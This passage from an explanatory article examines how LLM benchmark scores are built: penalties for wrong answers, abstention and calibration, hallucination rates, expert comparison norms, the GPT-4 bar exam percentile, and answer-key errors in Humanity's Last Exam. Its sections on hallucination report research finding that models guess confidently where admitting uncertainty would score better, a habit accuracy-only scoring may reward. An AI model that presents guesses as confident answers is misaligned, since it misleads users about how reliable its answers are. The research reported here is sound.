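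SuperGPQA separates the models better. The published ranks give correlations with accuracy of about 0.99 for the rephrased prompt, 0.96 for negative marking, 0.93 for elimination, 0.81 for probability allocation and 0.78 for answer until correct. Negative marking again changed the ranking little, and elimination changed it much less than on ARC.

Negative marking changes little because it uses the formula score's rule, which preserves the ranking when no model abstains. The strong GPT models rarely abstained. GPT models made up six of the ten models that abstained least on ARC and on MMLU, and six of the eight that abstained least on SuperGPQA. The threshold for answering is only $1/k$, so a model should nearly always answer, and these low abstention rates are not evidence of overconfidence.

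Command R+ abstained most on all three benchmarks and seems to have lost marks as a result. Its score of 75.1% on MMLU under number-right scoring implies about 66.8% under negative marking if it had answered every question, but it scored 61.8%. The 75.1% and 61.8% come from separate runs, but a five-point shortfall suggests that it skipped questions on which it would have beaten a blind guess. The same calculation gives 91.7% for GPT-5, which scored 92.0%.

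Some changes in rank probably reflect output format more than ability. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.3% on ARC under number-right scoring and 94.0% under negative marking, although negative marking can only lower the score for a given set of answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored exactly zero on ARC under probability allocation, although equal weights on every option would have scored above zero. Unreadable responses most likely explain both results.

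Answer-until-correct scoring produced the rankings closest to those on LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the model whose response they prefer. The scheme also rewards models for changing their answer after a wrong attempt. A blind guesser who never repeats an option averages 0.5, because the right answer is equally likely to come on any attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.29 on SuperGPQA, so it can't have used its retries well. GPT-5.2 ranked 18th by accuracy and third under this scheme.

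### Why abstention doesn't isolate knowledge

A score that allows abstention depends on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its actual rate of success, as well as on what the model knows. It also depends on how willing the model is to take a risk. Suppose three models have exactly the same knowledge of 100 four-option questions. Each knows 40 answers, can narrow another 40 questions to two options and has no idea about the last 20. Their expected scores depend on when they choose to answer:

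| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Always answers | Answers only when certain | Follows the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 53.3 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 40 | 40 |

The model that always answers scores 25 marks more than the cautious one with no penalty and 80 fewer with a penalty of 3, but none of that difference comes from knowledge. For models and human test-takers alike, a low score under negative marking may reflect little knowledge, misjudged chances of being right or too much caution.

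To follow the threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain but does not ensure that the model's estimate is accurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models abstention using confidence and a separate implicit threshold. Two models with the same confidence can therefore abstain at different rates if their thresholds differ.

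Confidence-based marking has the same problem, though it never lets a model abstain. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores, on average, $p$ marks at the lowest confidence level, $4p-2$ at the middle level and $9p-6$ at the highest. To maximise its expected score, it should choose the middle level when $p$ is between 2/3 and 4/5 and the highest when $p$ is above 4/5. A model that can answer correctly but chooses the lowest level gets one mark instead of the three it would get at the highest.

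Probability allocation can reward a model for expressing uncertainty. Command R7B had the lowest accuracy on SuperGPQA, at 15.3%, but ranked 12th under this scheme with a score of 0.529. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 39.4% but scored 0.463. If the scale gives zero for complete confidence in a wrong answer, as seems likely from the scores, then spreading probability equally over ten options earns 0.55. Command R7B could have earned most of its score by spreading probability widely.

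To separate a model's knowledge from its ability to judge when to abstain, a tester can report how many answers were right, wrong and withheld, along with the model's accuracy when it has to answer every question. This accuracy still includes lucky guesses, but comparing it with the other results shows whether the model abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

### How models respond to penalties

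Several experiments have tested whether models change their behaviour when the prompt states a penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on MedQA, MMLU and GPQA. In one condition, a right answer scored nothing and a wrong answer lost a mark, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

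The models could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it while answering questions. Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to submit the answer. When a right answer earned 1 mark and a wrong one lost 8, the separate prompts raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, out of a maximum of 1. Refusing every question would still have been better, with a score of zero. When a right answer earned 8 marks and a wrong one lost 1, the models should have answered everything, but the separate prompts made them too cautious and lowered the average from 0.400 to 0.364.

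*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 newer models on GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA, with penalties of up to 100 marks for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 marks per question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same with ten models on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence in deciding. Wang and colleagues then decided for each model whether it should answer, by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores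 at penalties of 10 or more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty well but fail to act on it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam only partly support this conclusion. All ten models still scored below zero after the change, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Their stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with average errors of 47 to 85 percentage points, so much of the problem on this test was that the models poorly estimated how likely they were to be wrong.

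Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to the stated rule. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of these differences. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues to 12 versions of four small open models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

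A high abstention rate is therefore not enough to show that a model's decisions depend on the penalty. A tester has to change the penalty and see whether the decisions change with it. Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the newest frontier models in the experiments date from late 2025, so it is unclear how well today's leading models would do.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers but has no answer options. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main index adds one for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. Under this penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model can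 score zero by being right and wrong equally often or by abstaining on every question.

A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}.$$

In late 2026, this rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate counts every wrong answer, including those that a model has good reason to believe, although people often describe it as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

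A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, at 67, because it knows more answers, not because it is unusually cautious. It got 79% of the questions right, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right.

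Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can also lower a model's score when it replaces an abstention with a right answer. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that the firm's overall index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions on 100 questions would earn 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. It would then earn 8 + 2 = 10 points. The main AA-Omniscience index does not have this problem, because another right answer always raises it.

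### Does accuracy scoring teach models to guess?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that accuracy-only evaluations encourage models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may name a date and be right by luck, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so they may favour models that guess. The paper's review of popular benchmarks found that most gave no credit for abstaining.

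They also tested how accuracy scoring affects a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, with the shares of wrong answers and abstentions worked out from the published scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
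| GPT-5 with the consistency check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.28 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of seven points. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the method no longer lowered accuracy. With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

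This shows that accuracy scoring can make a useful change look bad, but not how much such scoring has influenced the training of commercial models. Mohamadi and colleagues give more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, its error rate fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

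Other explanations of hallucination don't depend on test scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. It also points to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It treats both explanations as complementary to the argument about incentives. If they are right, better scoring could reduce unnecessary guesses but would not eliminate false answers.

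Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a practical objection to stating the penalty in every prompt. Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that follows a stated threshold on a test may still guess in ordinary use. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate suggests that developers can produce a cautious model even while most benchmarks reward guessing. Its score of 96.5% on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can be cautious on factual questions and still get a high multiple-choice score.

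## How expert scores for comparison are built

Calling a model "expert-level" means comparing its score with that of experts. The experts' score depends on whom the testers choose, which questions they ask, how much time and help they allow, and how much they pay. Some of these choices can change the experts' score by ten points or more, about as much as correcting for guessing lowers a score of 65%.

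### Who counts as an expert

A loose definition of "expert" usually lowers the expert score used for comparison, which makes the model look better. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. A model could easily beat one group and lose to another. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, more strictly required its experts to have a PhD in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory work and two years of Python. The experimenters checked their CVs.

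Even a highly qualified person may do badly on questions from a neighbouring field. To avoid this problem, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave each person questions that matched their speciality in *SciPredict*, a benchmark of questions about the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The panel was separate from the people who wrote the questions, and 74.4% of its members had doctorates. It averaged about 20%, while the 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%.

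Some of the matching was loose. The published list of specialities includes zoology under quantum and atomic physics, and software engineering under immunology. Poor matching lowers the norm, so true specialists might score higher than the panel's 20%. The panel scored 8.82% in chemistry, compared with 23.15% in biology and 26.00% in physics. Poor matching may not be the reason, since the models also scored lowest in chemistry.

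Those three percentages also give a rough idea of how precise the norm is. They match 9 right answers out of 102, 47 out of 203 and 26 out of 100. The three totals add up to 405, so each question probably received one human answer. If so, the norm has a standard error of about two points. The best model's score is about as uncertain, so the gap between them has a standard error of about three points. The model's six-point lead is only about twice that. The true uncertainty may be larger, because each expert answered several questions.

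About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one right answer, someone guessing at random would earn 10 to 13 points overall, so the experts scored only 7 to 10 points above chance.

When each expert answers only questions in their own subfield, the model is compared with a different specialist in each subfield. Their combined score is harder to beat than the score any one of them would get on the whole test. It is the right comparison for a claim that the model could replace a team of specialists, but it is too demanding for a claim about one typical scientist.

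### Time, resources and pay

A short time limit lowers expert scores if people run out of time. *AwarenessBench* told its participants to expect at most five hours for the whole test, while *ABC-Bench* allowed up to five hours for each task. Giving models and people the same number of hours may not be fair, because a model can read and write far faster than a person.

Web access usually raises the human scores used for comparison. *AwarenessBench* barred search engines and AI tools, and allowed only aids such as calculators and translation software. Whether that is fair depends on what the model can use. A model without web access can still use what it retained from its training data, which may include much of what a person would look up, so a ban on searching tends to favour the model. But web access would have spoiled Sehwag and colleagues' benchmark, because anyone who found the original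 paper could have read off the result, so they turned off web search for the models.

If experts use a chatbot, their score partly measures the chatbot. *ABC-Bench* prohibited AI help and checked for it by taking screenshots of participants' work and comparing their submissions with AI-generated answers. Undetected chatbot use would usually raise the expert norm and bring it closer to the models' scores.

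Low pay can reduce experts' effort and so lower the norm. *AwarenessBench* paid $70, and *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task. Someone who used the full five hours would have earned $14 an hour on the first and $40 an hour on the second. *AwarenessBench* paid only people whose submissions passed its quality checks. Such checks remove careless answers, but they can make the norm too high if they also remove honest participants who did badly.

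Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, went much further to get strong human results. Their test, which has no answer options, measures how well a person or model designs machine-learning experiments on eight research problems. A separate AI agent writes the code. They recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before starting. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total.

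An average human attempt cost $9,123, including wages of $119 an hour, while an attempt by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. For the cost of one human attempt, the model could have made more than 30, which would probably have moved the comparison in its favour.

### Whether experts may leave blanks

Under number-right scoring, each question an expert leaves blank lowers the expert score used for comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a specialist who leaves 20 questions blank loses about five marks, or 2.5 percentage points, that blind guessing would have earned on average. The loss is larger if the specialist could have ruled out some of the options. A model that answers every question therefore gains an advantage unrelated to knowledge. A fair test should either tell the experts to answer every question or use the formula score for both the experts and the model.

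A penalty for wrong answers can shift the comparison in the experts' favor, because experts may be better at choosing what to skip. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each experiment's result without running it. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

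Suppose each wrong answer loses one mark. An expert would then lose 0.9 marks on average by answering a question from the least feasible group and gain 0.6 by answering one from the most feasible group, so skipping the first group would raise the expert's score considerably. A model that is right 20% of the time in every group would lose 0.6 marks per answer on average, and its ratings would be no help in choosing which questions to skip. An expert and a model that both score 20% under number-right scoring could therefore get very different scores when blanks are allowed.

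### Mean, percentile or best attempt

The same panel of experts can produce very different scores for comparison, depending on which statistic the tester reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, gives an invented example in which 15 experts have a mean score of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be eight points above the mean but still inside the interval.

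An interval that wide implies that individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of about 19 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the same group of experts would give these norms:

| Statistic used as the norm | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 62% |
| Best of two experts, on average | 73% |
| Best of three experts, on average | 78% |
| 90th percentile | 86% |
| Best of all 15 experts, on average | 94% |

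Whether a model that scored 75% is "above expert level" or well below it depends on which expert it is compared with. It beat the average expert by 13 points, but the best expert would probably beat it by 19, so its developer and a critic could honestly make opposite claims.

A small panel costs less but gives a less precise mean score. With the same spread of scores, it would take about 55 experts to narrow the interval to five points either side of the mean. A panel of 12, the size of each group in *AwarenessBench*, would have an interval of about 12 points either side. If the invented test had four options per question, correcting for guessing would lower the mean to 49.3% and widen the interval, which would run from 35.6% to 63.1%.

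The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in recruitment. In the invented example, 13 of the 15 experts were based in the United States, and some came through referrals from other participants. If experts from one network know more than the profession as a whole, recruiting more of them will narrow the interval but leave the norm too high.

The best expert's score is the most demanding standard, but on a multiple-choice test part of that score is luck. If 15 specialists each knew exactly 53.3% of the answers on GPQA Diamond and guessed blindly at the rest, they would be expected to average 65%, and the best to score nearly 69%. The fair comparison for that top score is the best of 15 runs by the model, not the model's average.

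Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each task, from at least two people, with each model's average over six runs, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Even so, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A lead over the best of two or three well-paid specialists is better evidence of expert-level capability than a lead over the average of a poorly paid panel, although the best person in the profession may be much better than those specialists.

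### Reporting a human norm

Readers can judge these choices only if the developer reports them. McCaslin and colleagues set out three criteria for any evaluation that uses a human norm, each with a minimum and a requirement for full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications | How the tester recruited them, and any likely bias |
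| Results | A suitable summary of their scores | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the tester motivated participants, and the time they typically spent on a question |

Developers should report differences such as experts answering only a random subset of the questions or only those in their own field. In the invented example, microbiologists average 71.2% on their best topic and 58.3% on another, so the choice of questions could move the norm by about 13 points. The criteria don't mention blanks, but a difference in the rules on blanks would clearly count as a difference to report.

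All of this has to appear in the report on the model itself, even if someone else tested the people. Otherwise a developer could copy a norm such as GPQA's 65% without telling readers which questions the experts answered. If there is no human norm, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison. One option is a stronger model's score, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if every developer uses this comparison, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise.

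The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full credit by carefully describing an unpaid panel of three people from the wrong field. McCaslin and colleagues do warn that poorly motivated participants can produce an artificially low norm, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Pass marks and the Angoff method

Professional examinations usually have thousands of candidates, who sit them under the same conditions and have a strong reason to do well, so the average and the percentiles are precise. But most candidates are trying to enter the profession and are not experienced members of it. A percentile also compares a candidate only with the others who took the exam, so the same performance earns a higher percentile if a weaker group sits the next one.

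Many examining bodies therefore set the pass mark by judgement. The best-known way of doing this is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of specialists first agrees on what a borderline candidate can do, meaning someone who is only just competent enough to pass. Each judge then goes through the test and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of the judges' estimates, added up over all the questions. Here is a small example:

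| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.20 | 2.35 | 2.05 | 2.20 |

The pass mark is 2.2 out of 4, or 55%. The individual judges' totals range from 51% to 59%, which gives some idea of how much the pass mark depends on who is on the panel. In many versions of the method, the judges revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates did.

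Judges' estimates of how a borderline candidate would score should include lucky guesses. On a test of four-option questions, a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses blindly on the rest should score 62.5% on average. If the judges forget about guessing and set the pass mark at 50%, someone who knows only a third of the answers and guesses the rest will reach it on average. If they allow for guessing, the pass mark already includes the expected gain from it, so it is comparable only with a model's uncorrected score.

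A pass mark is usually easier to reach than an expert norm because it is set at the level of the weakest acceptable entrant. Examiners also set it on the assumption that the candidate is a person. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years with patients, and the examiners can rely on that experience without testing it. A model with the same score may have none of the other skills that people with that score usually have.

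McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar method for tests where a human norm isn't feasible. In their invented example, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds that scores of 45% to 65% suggest a moderately concerning capability and higher scores a highly concerning one. They rate whole scores, while Angoff judges rate single questions, and this makes it easier to overlook guessing. On a four-option test, a score of 45% is 27% after correction.

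### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI made the best-known percentile claim about AI when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. It said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which people take to become lawyers in much of the United States. Half of its marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400.

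Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4 came from. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for it. The figure roughly matched a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

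Martínez then compared the same 298 points with other groups. The July estimate comes from an Illinois chart. For the other two groups, Martínez used national data and assumed that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
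| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile on the whole exam among people who passed, instead of the 45th. Either figure places it slightly below the middle, down from the top tenth, with the same score. People who passed are the most relevant group for a claim about lawyers, but also the hardest to outscore, because the group excludes everyone who failed.

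The correction for guessing could not have exposed this problem, because it doesn't change percentiles when everyone answers every question. The table does show that GPT-4 ranked much higher on multiple choice than on written work, at the 69th percentile versus the 15th when compared with people who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original testers had graded the essays, so the written percentiles are less certain.

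These results are dated because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but they still illustrate how much a percentile depends on the comparison group.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the selection of questions

Some tests are called "expert-level" without reporting how human experts score on them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. The article describes a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but it gives no score for any panel of human specialists. "Expert-level" therefore refers to who wrote the questions and how hard they are, not to how well other experts do on them.

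About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest need an exact answer, which a blind guesser would almost never get right. Blind guessing would therefore earn at most 0.24 × 20% = 4.8% overall. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, plus or minus 0.6 points, which is lower than a blind guesser could expect.

The organisers tested each question on several models, including GPT-4o, before it could be submitted. A question that needed an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

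A short calculation shows how the filter pushes scores below chance. Suppose four models guess blindly at a five-option question, and it goes forward only if at most one of them is right. The chance that a particular model was right on a question that went forward is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^3}{0.8^4 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^3} = 0.125,$$

instead of the usual 0.2. If that model later repeated its answers, it would earn about 3% on the whole test. If it guessed afresh, it would return to 4.8%, because the filter can't remove future luck.

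Applying the usual correction to GPT-4o gives (2.7 − 4.8)/(100 − 4.8) = −2.2%. A negative score is usually a sign of misinformation or bad luck, but question selection is enough to explain this one. According to the article, the low scores are partly by design, and small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

This selection also affects comparisons with people. The filter removed questions that the models could answer but not questions that a specialist could answer, so a model as good as the specialists overall would have looked worse on the remaining questions. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used in the filtering. GPT-5, which came out after the test, scored 25.3%, though developers had access to the questions by then. GPQA Diamond's filter works in the opposite direction, favouring questions that its experts got right.

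### The dispute over HLE's answers

A filter that rejects questions models can answer tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question appears to fail. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed, or 16%. This figure is only illustrative, since some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Prizes of up to $5,000 per question may have made the problem worse, because a question could win only if the models failed it.

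Human review caught only some of the errors. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers did not expect reviewers to fully verify every solution. They later recruited students from top US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and discussed disagreements with the auditors and the question's author. After the first round, they removed or revised similar questions. The final estimated expert disagreement rate for the public set was 15.4%. If that estimate rests on 200 questions, its sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

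FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, got a worse result for biology and chemistry. Using human review and AI analysis, it judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

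HLE's organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them. When they counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, the rate rose to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases somebody found support for the answer in an old paper or a basic concept that others had missed. They add that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm.

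Their last argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for evidence that the answer was correct in general. An answer can be the best of five and still be wrong on its own. This defence is reasonable for those questions, but it also means that a right answer to them is weaker evidence of scientific knowledge.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole public set of Humanity's Last Exam using outside specialists, AI models and a final review by their own experts. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Only some of the revised questions had wrong answer keys, since many error types in their scheme concern only the published explanation and others the wording of the question. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified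 version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was faulty.

Part of that gain may come from how the questions were checked. The checkers looked at whether leading models reproduced the published answer, so questions on which models agreed with the key may have been more likely to pass. Still, the 30-to-40-point gain on faulty questions is hard to explain unless many of the original keys or questions were wrong.

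### The ceiling that wrong keys impose

If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, someone who always gives the true answer can expect a score of only $1-w$. Treating each disputed answer in HLE as a wrong key gives these ceilings:

| Estimate | Questions | Disputed answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' audit | Whole public set | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Organisers' review, several reviewers | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% |
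| Organisers' review, any single objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | 29% | 71% |

The dispute affects the total score much less than the scores for these subjects. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of HLE, so the difference between 18% and 29% changes the overall ceiling by only two points. The ceilings may also be too low, because when a reviewer disagrees with the answer key, the reviewer is sometimes wrong.

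The correction for guessing can take wrong keys into account. Let $x$ be the share of answers a test-taker knows and $c$ the chance baseline. Someone who knows the answer gets the mark only if the key is right, while a blind guesser matches the key equally often whether it is right or wrong. Expected accuracy is then

$$a = x(1-w) + (1-x)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a-c}{1-w-c}.$$

With no wrong keys, the formula gives the ordinary chance-adjusted accuracy. For GPT-5's 25.3% on HLE, correcting only for guessing gives 21.5%. Also correcting for a 15.4% rate of wrong keys gives 25.7%, so the two corrections almost cancel. The formula assumes that wrong keys are equally common among questions the model can answer without guessing and those it can't, which is doubtful when the filter favoured questions that models seemed to get wrong.

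Wrong answer keys limit expert scores as well as model scores. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a panel of specialists who answered every question correctly should score about 85%. A model that scored 85% would then match the best possible human result, even though it seemed to miss 15% of the questions. Unless 15.4% is an overestimate, a model could score higher only if it made the same mistakes as the question writers or had seen the answer key.

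## Comparisons and trials outside the multiple-choice format

No scoring formula can predict from a multiple-choice score how well a model will do at a different task. Correcting for guessing uses only the right and wrong answers on the test, and Frary warned against treating the corrected score even as a score on a fill-in-the-blank test. Finding out how well a model does at research or medicine requires testing it on that work.

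When Eltahir and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash four-option GPQA questions, it scored 88.7%, or 84.9% after correcting for guessing. It solved 68% of a set of research calculations in theoretical physics that had no answer options. Nobody could have worked out the physics score from the GPQA score, but the drop doesn't measure the effect of the format, because the physics problems were harder and the settings differed.

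### Research calculations in physics

The physics score comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished problems by specialists in 11 areas. Contributors most often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the published answer no longer applied. One problem is to find the four-dimensional version of a result that physicists had worked out for a five-dimensional spacetime. A solver has to find the relevant paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 went wrong by using the five-dimensional formulas.

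When the natural answer was a formula, Chandra and colleagues asked for its value at particular inputs, which let a program check the answers. Guessing would almost never produce the right number, so the chance baseline is close to zero and the scores need no correction for guessing.

They tested five agents, meaning models connected to tools that let them write and run code. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without:

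| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The only problem it failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question. All five agents failed this problem both times.

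With only 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-6 Astra's 98% score extends from about 89% to nearly 100%. It solved three fewer problems without web search, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small differences between the runs that models have memorised much of the physics literature. They also can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems.

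No panel of physicists took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, which shows how much work is involved but not how often the expert would be right. The answer key provides the nearest thing to a human score. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong until the contributors rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them; the model had been right. If there were, say, four such problems, the specialists' first attempts were right on at most 46 of the 50, in their own fields. This check would miss an error that the model and the contributor had both made.

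Unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve, so the scores should be closer to what a physicist would see in ordinary use. But they left out important open problems, which contributors were better off publishing. A calculation with a checkable answer also comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard, though they did not measure this. The results are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do a specialist's calculations, but much weaker evidence that it could do the specialist's job.

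### Diagnosing patients step by step

Some comparisons in medicine use a measured human score. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against physicians in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works.

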